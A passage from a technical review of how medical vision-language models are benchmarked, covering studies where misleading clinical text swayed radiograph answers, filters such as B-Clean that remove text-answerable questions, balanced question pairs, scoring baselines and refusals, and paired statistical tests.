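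The starting figure of 100% exaggerates the fall, because the 348 questions include some that the model answered correctly by luck. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest with 20% accuracy, about 43% of its correct answers were lucky, and it would have scored only about 66% on a second run without any misleading text. But luck can't explain why the errors favored the colleague's choice. In such a run, each wrong option would have received about 9% of the answers, whereas the colleague's choice received 68%.

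The paper's abstract understates the suggestion by calling it mild. A colleague who has taken the history and found that the symptoms fit a disease is giving evidence that a doctor would take into account.

### Exchanging reports between patients

In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) changed the text and the image in turn. They used 10,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, which the models had to classify as normal or abnormal, and 2,000 laser scans of eyes that were healthy or had glaucoma. Each image came with a report or clinical notes. For a text swap, they kept the image and used text from a patient with the opposite label, while for an image swap they kept the text and changed the image.

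The six open models depended mostly on the text. On the radiographs, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy after a text swap, and more than 75% of Qwen2-VL's answers went from right to wrong. The paper calculates that percentage over all cases, so at most 25% of the answers can have gone from wrong to right, and Qwen2-VL's accuracy must have fallen by at least 50 points. Image swaps had little effect. The models also became overconfident after text swaps, often giving high probabilities to wrong answers.

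In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues repeated their test with newer models on 1,000 radiographs, half normal and half abnormal. The table gives accuracy for six of the eight systems they tested.

| Model | Original pair | Text swapped | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% |
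| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81% | 20% | 80% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 79% | 26% | 74% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% | 72% |

The last two columns show the same finding in two ways, as a collapse in accuracy when the text changes and as stable accuracy when the image changes. Both swaps pair a radiograph that has one label with a text that has the other. The correct answer is the one that fits the image after a text swap and the one that fits the text after an image swap. Every yes-or-no answer fits either the image or the text, so the two accuracies should add up to about 100%, as they do in every row. GPT-5's answer matched the text in about 82% of the conflicts. A model that classified every radiograph correctly and ignored the text would have scored 100% after the text swap and 0% after the image swap.

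It is less clear whether GPT-5 was wrong to rely on the text. It scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone, so relying on the text was reasonable, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the text belonged to another patient. The text also had a built-in advantage, because a program derived the MIMIC-CXR labels from the radiologists' reports.

GPT-5 does not follow every text it receives. In another test, Restrepo and colleagues added up to five older reports, mostly on other parts of the body, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI. The reports were normal when the current radiograph was abnormal, and vice versa. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish a text about another examination from one presented as describing the patient's current condition.

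### Misleading text against misleading pictures

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark of 240 chest radiographs. For each one, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The models picked one of 12 labels, first from the radiograph alone and then with added context. The context was the reason for the examination, an earlier report, a preliminary note on the current radiograph, an earlier radiograph or an arrow drawn on the image. Each type of context had a reliable and a misleading version. The misleading texts suggested the wrong finding, the misleading earlier radiograph came from another patient who had that finding, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the correct finding.

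The table shows averages over ten models, counting only the cases that each model had answered correctly from the radiograph alone. The last column gives the share of new errors under misleading context that matched the chosen wrong finding.

| Added context | Became wrong, reliable version | Became wrong, misleading version | New errors matching the wrong finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
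| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier radiograph | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The reliable versions provide a baseline for how often answers change without misleading content. Another patient's radiograph overturned 35.7% of the correct answers, but the patient's own earlier radiograph overturned 29.2%, so only about 6 points of the effect can come from the misleading content. For the preliminary note, the difference between the misleading and reliable versions is 65 points.

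Much of the instability probably comes from weak image reading. Given only the radiograph, the ten models averaged about 24%, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Llama-3.2-11B scored 8.3%, so all 20 of its correct answers could have been luck, and changing them is not evidence that it abandoned a correct reading of the image. However, excluding the models that scored below 20% hardly changed the gap between text and pictures.

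Lee and colleagues emphasize that gap. When the misleading context was text, 74.6% of the new errors matched the wrong finding, compared with 17.6% when it was visual. They describe this as a stronger pull from text, but the two kinds of context were not equally clear. A second radiologist reviewed 51 cases and judged that the misleading reason for examination and earlier report implied the wrong finding in all of them. Nobody checked whether the models could recognize that finding in the other patient's radiograph. A radiograph can't often lead models to a particular diagnosis if they identify the finding in only a quarter of radiographs. A fairer comparison would use only those earlier radiographs that the model labels with the wrong finding when shown them alone.

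### A second picture as the misleading context

A picture can mislead newer models. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 real chest radiographs with 80 synthetic patient photographs, two for each radiograph. One photograph shows a sign of the disease that the radiograph suggests, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox beside a radiograph that fits chickenpox pneumonia. The other shows the same person with something that looks similar but is unrelated, such as acne.

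Such pairs would be hard to find in real data, because medical datasets rarely include both a radiograph and a photograph of the same patient, and this design also needs a second photograph that differs only in the skin. An image generator can change the skin while keeping the face, pose and background the same. Banerjee and colleagues revised the generated pictures until physicians approved them, and matched the pictured person's age and sex to the radiograph's records.

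Three frontier models described each photograph alone and then together with the radiograph. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared the descriptions with what the photographs showed. Each percentage below is out of 40 photographs.

| Model | Invented a sign in the unrelated photograph: alone | With radiograph | Missed a sign in the matching photograph: alone | With radiograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
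| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Adding the radiograph raised the number of unrelated photographs described as showing an invented sign from 39 to 59 out of 120. GPT-6 Astra correctly noted pale-yellow nail polish in one photograph. When the same photograph came with a radiograph showing fluid around both lungs, the model described thickened, discolored nails. These are a sign of yellow nail syndrome, which can cause such fluid.

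The models did better on the matching photographs when they had the radiograph, but not necessarily because they read the photographs better. A model that tends to report signs that fit the radiograph will miss fewer real signs and report more false ones. Whether its total errors rise or fall depends on how often the two images belong to the same disease, which the benchmark fixes at half.

The published examples all show invented signs that fit the radiograph, but Banerjee and colleagues do not count how many errors were of this kind. A count like the one in *MC-CXR* would show how strongly the radiograph influences the errors. Adding a condition with a normal radiograph would also help, because any second image might make descriptions less accurate.

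### When following the text is reasonable

Radiologists read images together with the patient's history as part of standard practice. A model that follows the text against an unclear image may therefore be doing what a good doctor would do. Bayes' rule shows when this is right:

odds after the image = odds from the history × likelihood ratio of the image

Suppose the young man's history makes a pneumothorax four times as likely as not (the figures here are invented). His radiograph is blurred and shows no lung edge, a finding that is twice as common without a pneumothorax as with one. The odds fall from 4 to 2, so pneumothorax is still the better answer. If the radiograph is sharp instead, and a missing edge is 50 times as common without a pneumothorax as with one, the odds fall from 4 to 0.08, a probability of about 7%, and it is a mistake to keep the diagnosis.

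Some published errors may belong to the first case. *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* reports that models diagnosing bone tumors sometimes followed the text despite obvious signs of cancer in the image. The images were smartphone photographs of screens, with glare and distortion. The study had no clean versions for comparison, so it can't show whether the errors came from poor image quality or too much trust in the text.

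Varying the image quality would help show whether a model follows misleading text because the image is unclear. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) varied the quality of everyday and surreal photographs that contradict a model's prior, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. In nearly all of the 11 open models, the answer followed the image more often when the image was clearer and when the prior was weaker. Both effects are in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between items. A medical version could blur a radiograph in steps while keeping the misleading text. If a model still followed the text at full sharpness, an unclear image could not be the reason.

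A designer can establish that an image is decisive by having doctors answer from the image alone and keeping only the questions on which they agree. The doctors should then answer again with the misleading text. If the text changes their answers as well as the model's, either the image was not decisive or the text was too strong. Buckley and colleagues instead chose 348 questions that the model had answered correctly. In their pneumothorax example, only 55% of the people who took the quiz chose the correct answer.

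It also helps to ask what is visible instead of what disease the patient has. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, collected 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of ordinary anatomy, with simple questions such as how many fingers a hand has. Three medical students averaged 83% on the rare anatomy and 91% on the ordinary. The 25 models averaged 28% and 71%. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, the models answered that there were two in 96% of cases. The students' scores are good evidence that most of these questions can be answered from the images. The models were misled by their own bias toward normal anatomy, not by the text, but a designer could easily add a false note that the hand or kidneys were normal.

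In *Medical-Checklist* (2026), Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani keep the image and replace one medical term in its caption at random, and the model must pick the true caption. Most of the false captions make no medical sense, so a model might reject them without looking at the image. A text-only control would show whether this happens. Misleading texts can also differ in how convincing they are. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* acknowledges that it did not standardize this for its wrong diagnoses.

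An image that is decisive for a radiologist may still be unclear to the model. If the model answers correctly from the image alone in repeated runs, then changes its answer to match conflicting text, it has put too much weight on the text. If it could never read the image, it had little besides the text to base an answer on. Both failures could harm a patient, but the second calls for better image reading, and instructing the model to rely on the image would not help.

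Such an instruction had some effect on GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues retested it on the 73 radiographs it had originally classified correctly without context. With the usual prompt, the misleading preliminary note made 76.7% of the answers wrong. Naming the image as the primary evidence left this almost unchanged, at 75.3%, but telling the model to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed with it lowered the figure to 41.1%. Part of the original effect therefore came from not telling the model which source to prefer. The errors that remained despite this instruction are harder to justify, although some of the 73 original answers were probably lucky guesses.

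## Selecting questions that need the image

Comparing results with and without images also suggests a way to build a better benchmark, by keeping the questions that models get right with the image and wrong without it. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Japanese licensing examinations for health professions, tested models on the same questions with and without the images. Each question then has one of four outcomes: right both times, wrong both times, right only with the image, or right only without it.

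| Without the image | With the image | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The model read the image, or guessed luckily |
| Right | Right | The text was enough, or the answer without the image was a lucky guess |
| Right | Wrong | The image misled the model, or the answer without it was a lucky guess |
| Wrong | Wrong | The question is too hard, the model ignored the image, or the answer key is wrong |

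The full rule keeps only questions that a model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Researchers can't apply it to the models they want to score, because each model would then automatically score 100% with the image. They usually apply only the second half, keeping every question that models get wrong without the image, including those they also get wrong with it.

### B-Clean step by step

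Asadi and colleagues call their version of this filter B-Clean. It compares a fixed group of candidate models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every candidate on all the questions without images, and list the questions that each one answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that is on any of the lists.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove the questions it can answer too.
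4. Run all the candidates with images on the remaining questions.

B-Clean needs no new questions. Asadi and colleagues argue that a newly written public benchmark soon becomes outdated because it inevitably ends up in training data, whereas B-Clean works on any existing benchmark. They applied it, without the optional step, to three benchmarks. The last three columns give accuracy with images before and after filtering.

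| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in each benchmark. The MMMU-Pro scores are good evidence that the models used the images, because they answered about 70% of the remaining questions correctly with the images, and no model had answered any of those questions correctly without them.

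Filtering changed the rankings on MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that answering from the text had inflated the original scores. But Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after filtering, and only the other two models swapped places. After filtering, those two were about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA and five on MMMU-Pro, so another run could easily reverse their order.

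### How many questions luck removes

A model that needs the image to answer a five-option question still has a 20% chance of guessing correctly without it, and a single lucky guess by any candidate removes the question. If m models guess independently among k options, the share of image-dependent questions that the filter removes by luck is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^m

If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten models, it is 89%. Removing every question that any of three guessing models answered correctly would therefore discard about half of a benchmark, even if every question needed the image.

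The 74% of MedXpertQA that was removed therefore includes questions that models guessed correctly as well as questions they can answer from the text. If x is the share that at least one of the three models can reliably answer without the image, and luck removes 49% of the rest, then x + 0.49(1 − x) = 0.743, so x is about 50%. If the models always made the same guesses, luck would remove only 20% of the image-dependent questions, and x would be about 68%.

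The published counts show how much the models' correct answers overlapped. On MicroVQA without images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly, Gemini-2.5-Pro 468 and Gemini-3-Pro 335. If the models' successes were independent, about 219 questions would have survived the filter, close to the actual 240. For MedXpertQA, the same calculation gives 354, but 514 survived. The models thus tended to succeed on the same MedXpertQA questions, as expected if the text revealed those answers. On MicroVQA, the text may more often have narrowed the options without determining the answer, leaving each model with a good chance of guessing correctly.

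Repeating the test would save many of the questions that need the image. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. This test withheld the question text instead of an image. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the answer options, eight times, in a random order each time, and Ovcharov removed a question if the model chose correctly at least five times. Random guessing reaches that threshold for 2.7% of questions. With five options and three models, the same rule would remove about 3% of the image-dependent questions by luck instead of 49%. Repetition doesn't help if a model consistently prefers one option for no good reason and that option happens to be correct.

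### What the filter leaves behind

The filter changes the mix of good questions as well as reducing their number. A question survives only if every candidate gets it wrong without the image, which favors questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Suppose the tall, thin man of 22 with sudden chest pain turns out to have a rib fracture, clearly visible on his radiograph. Models would choose pneumothorax from the history, so the question would survive. It is a fair test of image reading, but a benchmark full of such cases penalizes models for using case histories in a way that is usually right.

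Questions with a wrong answer key also tend to remain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and the models can work out the true answers from the text. Those answers don't match the key, so they count as errors and all 50 questions remain. If a quarter of the other 950 also remain, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 17%. A model that reads the images perfectly would be marked wrong on all 50.

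These effects may explain why the MicroVQA scores fell to between 15% and 23%, around the 20% expected from guessing. A model that can't interpret an image may give the same answer it would give without one, and the filter selected questions for which that answer was wrong.

The MicroVQA counts also indicate that the surviving questions differ from those removed. GPT-5.1 had answered 586 questions incorrectly without images. B-Clean removed 346 of these because a Gemini model had answered them correctly. With images, GPT-5.1 answered at least 43% of those 346 correctly, but only 15% of the remaining 240. If luck alone had determined which questions were removed, the two shares should have been similar, so the remaining questions must have been harder, more misleading or more often faulty. The original rule was meant to keep questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image, but B-Clean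 discarded at least four fifths of them.

A second run without images, on the surviving questions only, would give a better baseline. Some answers vary between runs, so the candidates would probably score above zero this time. Subtracting that score from the score with images would give an estimate of how much the images help on these questions.

### Why the scores are not absolute

Adding another candidate to B-Clean removes more questions and can change every other model's score. A model outside the group also has an advantage, because the filter has not removed the questions it would answer correctly without images. An outside model that guessed at random would score about 20%, while a candidate that ignored the images and repeated the answers it gave without them would score zero. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as absolute scores or comparing them with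 those of models outside the group.

The comparison may be uneven even within the group. If a model usually declines to answer when the image is missing, the filter removes few questions because of it. When the images are restored, that model can still score points by answering from the text, but the filter has already removed the questions on which a model more willing to answer without images could do the same.

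### A text-only score of 5%

Wang and colleagues built MedQA-MM by selecting from 4,432 questions in MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA and the medical part of MMMU. They checked that the images were available, scored the questions for difficulty and dependence on the image, filtered out or repaired shortcuts, and removed confirmed cases in which a medical device gave the answer away. This left 1,000 questions, or 22.6% of the candidates.

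| Input | Accuracy on MedQA-MM |
|---|---|
| Question and options, no image | 5.21% |
| Options only | 12.33% |
| Image and options, no question | 28.47% |
| Everything | 26.59% |

A model that learned nothing from the text would get about 200 of 1,000 five-option questions right, with a standard deviation of about 13. A score of 5.21% is 52 correct answers, far too few to be bad luck. The models must have systematically preferred wrong options on these questions, and the questions must have been selected for that reason. The text of the questions therefore still contains information about the answers. Choosing at random among the four options that the model rejected would score about 24%, compared with 20% for guessing among all five.

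The low text-only score also makes the images look more useful. Adding the image raised average accuracy by 21 points on MedQA-MM, compared with about 9 points on the full six sets of questions. The MedQA-MM gain starts from a text-only score of 5.21%, which is below the chance level of 20%. The score with everything supplied is less than 7 points above chance.

Adding the question text to the image and options lowered accuracy slightly, which could happen if the filter favored questions with misleading text. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check for this in 300 wrong answers from three models. It flagged the question text as contributing to the error in 32 of them, and medical experts who reviewed 100 of the 300 agreed with it in 92% of cases. Misleading text therefore explains part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

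In a separate review of 70 errors, experts attributed 29 mainly to faults in the question or data, more than to any other cause. This fits the expectation that filtering concentrates faulty questions. But faulty questions produce errors on any benchmark, so confirming the expectation would require a similar review of the unfiltered sets.

### Models that took no part in the filtering

A model unrelated to those used for filtering should score closer to chance on the text alone, or above chance if it can use cues that the others missed. The difference was large for the Ukrainian legal questions. Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5 for filtering and kept 8,128 questions, of which it answered only 20.4% correctly from the options alone, compared with 25% expected by chance. On the same questions, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%.

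Most of the weaker models scored close to chance on the filtered set, so a researcher who tested only those models would have thought it free of cues. The filter did remove questions with real cues, since 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% on the questions it rejected, but it missed cues that only stronger models could use.

Memorization doesn't seem to explain the high scores. When Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked for its exact wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost perfectly in 8.6% of cases. But it answered those questions no more accurately than the others.

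The image benchmark MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer. Yet in the first step of B-Clean, the three newer models correctly answered 45% to 50% of the remaining questions without images, where guessing would score 25%. Developers of a filtered benchmark should therefore report text-only scores from strong models that were not used in the filtering, and repeat the test as new models appear.

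### When the image is enough without the question

Removing text cues can leave questions that models can answer from the image and options alone. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, measured image-only and text-only shortcuts in 23 visual question answering benchmarks, none of them specifically medical. They took a majority vote of three models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. To test the image alone, they replaced each question with one from another item but kept the original image and options. To test the text alone, they replaced the image instead. Replacing both gave a baseline.

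On the Chinese version of MMBench, a general benchmark, the models scored 80% with the correct question and image. They scored 70% with the wrong question, compared with 34% with the wrong image and 28% with both wrong. The answer options can reveal what the original question was about. If a picture shows two animals and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory", a model can infer that the question is about their relationship.

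Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both inputs. Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text bias had often introduced image bias. The comparison is weaker evidence that these efforts were the cause, because most of the benchmarks also differ in many other ways. Testing the same set of questions before and after an effort to remove text bias would isolate its effect.

In medicine, a high image-only score isn't always a defect. Many picture quizzes just ask for the diagnosis, so a doctor who sees the photograph and the options hardly needs to read the question. The score is a problem if the benchmark claims to test how well a model combines a scan with a case history.

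### Asking doctors which questions need the image

Doctors can judge whether a question needs its image without running any model, so their selection doesn't depend on a particular group of models. The Microsoft researchers who withheld images from journal questions also had clinicians rate medical benchmarks on ten scales from 1 to 3. Five scales covered reasoning, such as the number of steps and the need for clinical context. The other five covered the images, including how much visual detail mattered and whether the text alone was enough ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Each rating was the median of scores from three board-certified clinicians.

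The clinicians' agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.90 for whether the text was enough, 0.86 for clinical context and 0.67 for visual detail. These values rest on fewer than ten benchmarks, so a few different ratings could change them noticeably. Because the clinicians rated whole benchmarks, their ratings can help a researcher choose between the *JAMA* and *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but not decide which individual questions to keep.

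In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) classified each of their 286 image questions, which came from Polish specialist examinations held between 2023 and 2026. They judged the image unnecessary in 15 questions, complementary to the text in 131 and dominant in 140. "Dominant" meant that the text contained no substantial clinical information.

Even on these 140 questions, GPT-5.6 scored 54.3% without the image and 73.6% with it, where guessing would score 20%. With reasoning turned off, it scored 42.9% without the image and 72.1% with it, so reasoning helped much more when the image was missing. Pokrywka and colleagues judged memorization to be negligible, but they tested a smaller GPT model for it, not GPT-5.6.

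One of the examination's questions shows how a model can do this. It includes a CT scan of a patient with a head injury and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, and the fifth describes bleeding beneath that membrane. Anyone who knows both conditions can identify the fifth as false without seeing the scan. A doctor might still reasonably say that the question needs the image, because it is about the condition on the scan.

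Doctors can check that the image supports the answer and that the answer key is correct, which removes faulty questions that a model-based filter would keep. Models can find clues in the answer options that doctors overlook.

### One question, two images, opposite answers

Balanced pairs limit text shortcuts by asking the same yes-or-no question about two images, one for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no. A deterministic model that uses only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it gets exactly one right in every pair and scores 50%, however much it has learned about the wording. A model that answers yes at random with probability p also scores 50% on average, because it expects p + (1 − p) = 1 correct answer per pair.

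This can be established without running a model and will hold for future models too. It also applies to multiple-choice questions. If a question with five options is paired with five images, each making a different option correct, any strategy based only on the text averages 20% accuracy.

A second question can rule out strategies that use only the image. For example, radiograph A might show a pneumothorax and no fluid around the lungs, while radiograph B shows fluid and no pneumothorax.

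| Question | Radiograph A | Radiograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a pneumothorax? | Yes | No |
| Is there fluid around the lungs? | No | Yes |

When two questions are each asked about two images, and every question and every image has one yes and one no answer, a model that ignores either the image or the question scores 50%. Madaan and colleagues found four benchmarks that required both inputs. Two of them, POPE and MME, ask questions with opposite answers about the same images. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture, the three models together scored 90% with the correct image and question, 56% with the wrong image and 50% with the wrong question.

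Pairs do not stop a model from using shortcuts inside the image, such as a chest drain that gives away a pneumothorax. They are also hard to build around detailed case histories, because the same history must fit both patients. Pairs work best for short questions about visible findings, and a benchmark of diagnosis from the whole record will usually need other controls.

### Private and refreshed test sets

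Keeping a test set private, or replacing it regularly, protects mainly against memorization. Asadi and colleagues recommend both, but their text-only model still succeeded on ReXVQA's private test set. A private question can contain the same text cues as a public one, so private sets also need controls without images.

A model can still benefit from having memorized the parts of a benchmark that a refresh leaves unchanged. *CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on independently written versions that require the same answer and reasoning. For ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, the rewritten versions kept the original options. A model that had memorized the text of the correct option could still recognize it, and the comparison would miss this. A medical benchmark that rewrote its questions but kept the options and images would have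 the same weakness.

Another approach is to change the questions in response to a model's answers. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes such a test based on MedQA, a set of text-only medical questions. It starts with the original questions and carries forward those that a model answers correctly. Unlike B-Clean, which removes lucky guesses, this selection keeps them. The researcher should therefore also repeat the original questions and subtract any fall in that score from the fall on the changed questions.

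## Scoring the control conditions

A control condition's score supports a claim about image use only when there is a baseline to compare it with. A score of 55% without images may be well above what a model would get by guessing at random, or below what it would get by always answering "no".

### Four reference levels

The lowest reference level is chance. The second is the best constant answer, the highest score a model could get by giving the same answer to every question. The third is the score of a text-only model, which shows how well a model can do from the wording alone. The fourth is the score of an image-only model, which shows how well a model can do from the scans without seeing the question.

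Results on the chest radiograph questions that Lotfinia and colleagues used show why comparing a model's score with chance is not enough. Two multimodal systems, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), received every radiograph but scored below both the text-only MedGemma-27B-text (55.3%) and answering no to every question (52.0%).

That 55.3% averages very different results. On the 452 questions in which every finding is present, the text-only model scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points on the questions both answered, but always answering yes scores 100% there. On 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix of answers, the text-only model scored 46.4%, while always answering no scores 53.6%. Both scores are below that of the best constant answer, so neither shows diagnostic skill.

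The correct answer is no for 576 of the 696 questions about report sentences, so always answering no scores 83%. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B beat the text-only model by about 29 points of accuracy on these questions, but this is not strong evidence that they use the images. In balanced accuracy, their leads shrink to 0.9 and 0.6 points, and neither is statistically significant.

Lotfinia and colleagues' main comparison uses balanced accuracy on only the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the radiograph. Gemma-4-26B, the best multimodal system, scored 63.4%, and the text-only model scored 53.0%.

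The image-only RAD-DINO classifier scored 66.0% on the 1,400 of these questions that it could answer. It outscored each multimodal system on the questions they shared, so the radiographs contained usable information that the vision-language models missed. The classifier had some advantages. Its training images included 289 of the 1,400 test radiographs, although it did worse on those (61.9%) than on the others (66.9%). It also learned from labels produced in the same way as the test labels, so it may have picked up their conventions.

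### Refusals and other non-answers

Without the images, GPT-4o answered only six of the 175 journal questions correctly (3.4%) because of refusals. This score doesn't show how well it guessed when it did answer. If it answered 30 questions, six correct would be 20%, the rate expected by chance, but if it answered 15, six correct would be 40%, twice that rate.

Refusals can also count both for and against a model in the same study. The Microsoft researchers combine several tests into one robustness score. One component penalizes a fall in accuracy when the images are missing, and another penalizes accuracy above chance without them. By their formulas, GPT-4o's tendency to refuse gives it a larger penalty than GPT-5 on the first component (0.12 compared with 0.07) but no penalty on the second, where GPT-5's is 0.22.

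In the chest radiograph tests, the text-only model declined 251 of the sentence questions and asked for the image, which is sensible for a model without one. Lotfinia and colleagues leave non-answers out of their main figures. Counting them as wrong lowers the model's score on all the questions from 55.3% to 49.8%, below the 52.0% it would get by always answering no. This scoring also widens Gemma-4-26B's lead over the text-only model from 13.5 to 17.5 points, because Gemma-4-26B declined far fewer questions. Giving each non-answer half a point, the expected result of a guess, would put the text-only model at 54.8%.

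No single figure is right for every purpose, so researchers should report three: accuracy on the answered questions, the share of non-answers, and accuracy on all questions with non-answers counted as wrong. When comparing two conditions, they should also report accuracy on the questions the model answered in both, because it may decline the hardest ones.

Models fail to answer for different reasons, and some are faults of the test. DeepSeek-R1-7B, the other text-only model, gave no final answer to 152 questions, nearly always because it ran out of its 2,048 tokens. With 8,192 tokens, it answered almost everything, but its accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Prompt wording matters more than the token limit. When the prompt no longer asked for a single word, the share of 452 questions answered fell to 0% for MedGemma-27B-text and 0.2% for Mistral-Small-4-119B. LLaVA-Med-7B mostly returned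 nothing, but the program that reads the answers recorded a few of its outputs as "no" because it found the word in sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". Reading a sample of the raw outputs would catch such errors.

### Comparing the same questions under two conditions

In a paired comparison, only the questions on which the model's result changed show the direction of the effect. Zafar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 400 questions, once with the real images and once with shuffled ones. With the shuffled images, the model lost 107 correct answers and gained 56, as calculated earlier. Its result on the other 237 questions was the same both times.

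McNemar's test uses only the changed results. If shuffling made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (107 − 56) / √(107 + 56) ≈ 4.0

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction occurs by chance 5% of the time, and one beyond 4.0 less than once in 10,000 times, so the effect is almost certainly real.

The test doesn't give the size of the effect, which needs a confidence interval. With n questions, b losses and c gains, the 95% interval for the fall in accuracy is approximately

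(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the fall is 12.8 points, plus or minus 6.1. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 400 questions would give plus or minus 6.9, so pairing narrows the interval only a little. It helps much more when few answers change. With 30 losses and 10 gains, the fall would be 5 points, plus or minus 3.1, but an unpaired calculation would still give about 6.9, and the interval would include zero.

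The paired bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by simulation. The researcher draws 400 questions at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each question keeps its results from both conditions. The researcher calculates the difference between the conditions, repeats the draw thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. This also works for measures whose intervals have no simple formula, such as balanced accuracy.

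Resampling should reflect how the data were collected. Zafar and colleagues resampled questions separately within each of their four benchmarks, 10,000 times, so that every simulated test kept the same mix of benchmarks. Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients instead of questions, because their 2,548 questions came from only 1,608 people. A model tends to get questions about the same person's radiographs right or wrong together, so resampling those questions separately would make the confidence interval too narrow.

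### How many questions are enough

For a single score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n).

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 175 | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 2,500 | ±2 points |

On the 175 journal questions without images, GPT-5 scored 37.7% and o4-mini scored 33.7%. The difference is seven questions, which is too few to rank the models. Results for parts of a benchmark are even less certain. CORAL's accuracy on PathVQA was 5 points lower than the original model's, but with only 100 questions, the interval runs from 17 points lower to 7 points higher.

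Running the same questions again doesn't add questions. In the Microsoft test that replaced the pictures in 40 journal questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.83% with the originals. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that figure, but 97 out of 120 does, so each question probably counted three times. A reader who took the test to have 120 independent questions would calculate a margin of 9 points near 50%. The true margin lies between 9 and 15, and it depends on how strongly the answers to the same question agree. If ρ is their correlation and r the number of runs, the effective number of questions is

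n × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between repeated runs of the same question is 0.7, running 40 questions three times gives as much information as running 50 independent questions once, and the margin of error is about 14 points. GPT-5's fall of 32 points in that test is too large to be chance even with 40 questions, but GPT-4o's rise of 5 points could be.

Repetition is still useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same. In Lotfinia and colleagues' question set, 88 combinations of radiograph and finding appeared at least twice. Most systems gave the same answer every time, while Gemma-4-26B changed its answer on one combination and DeepSeek-R1-7B on four. Further runs of models this stable would add almost no information.

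### Many comparisons and small differences

A study with eight systems and several conditions can contain dozens of comparisons. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, along with every smaller one.

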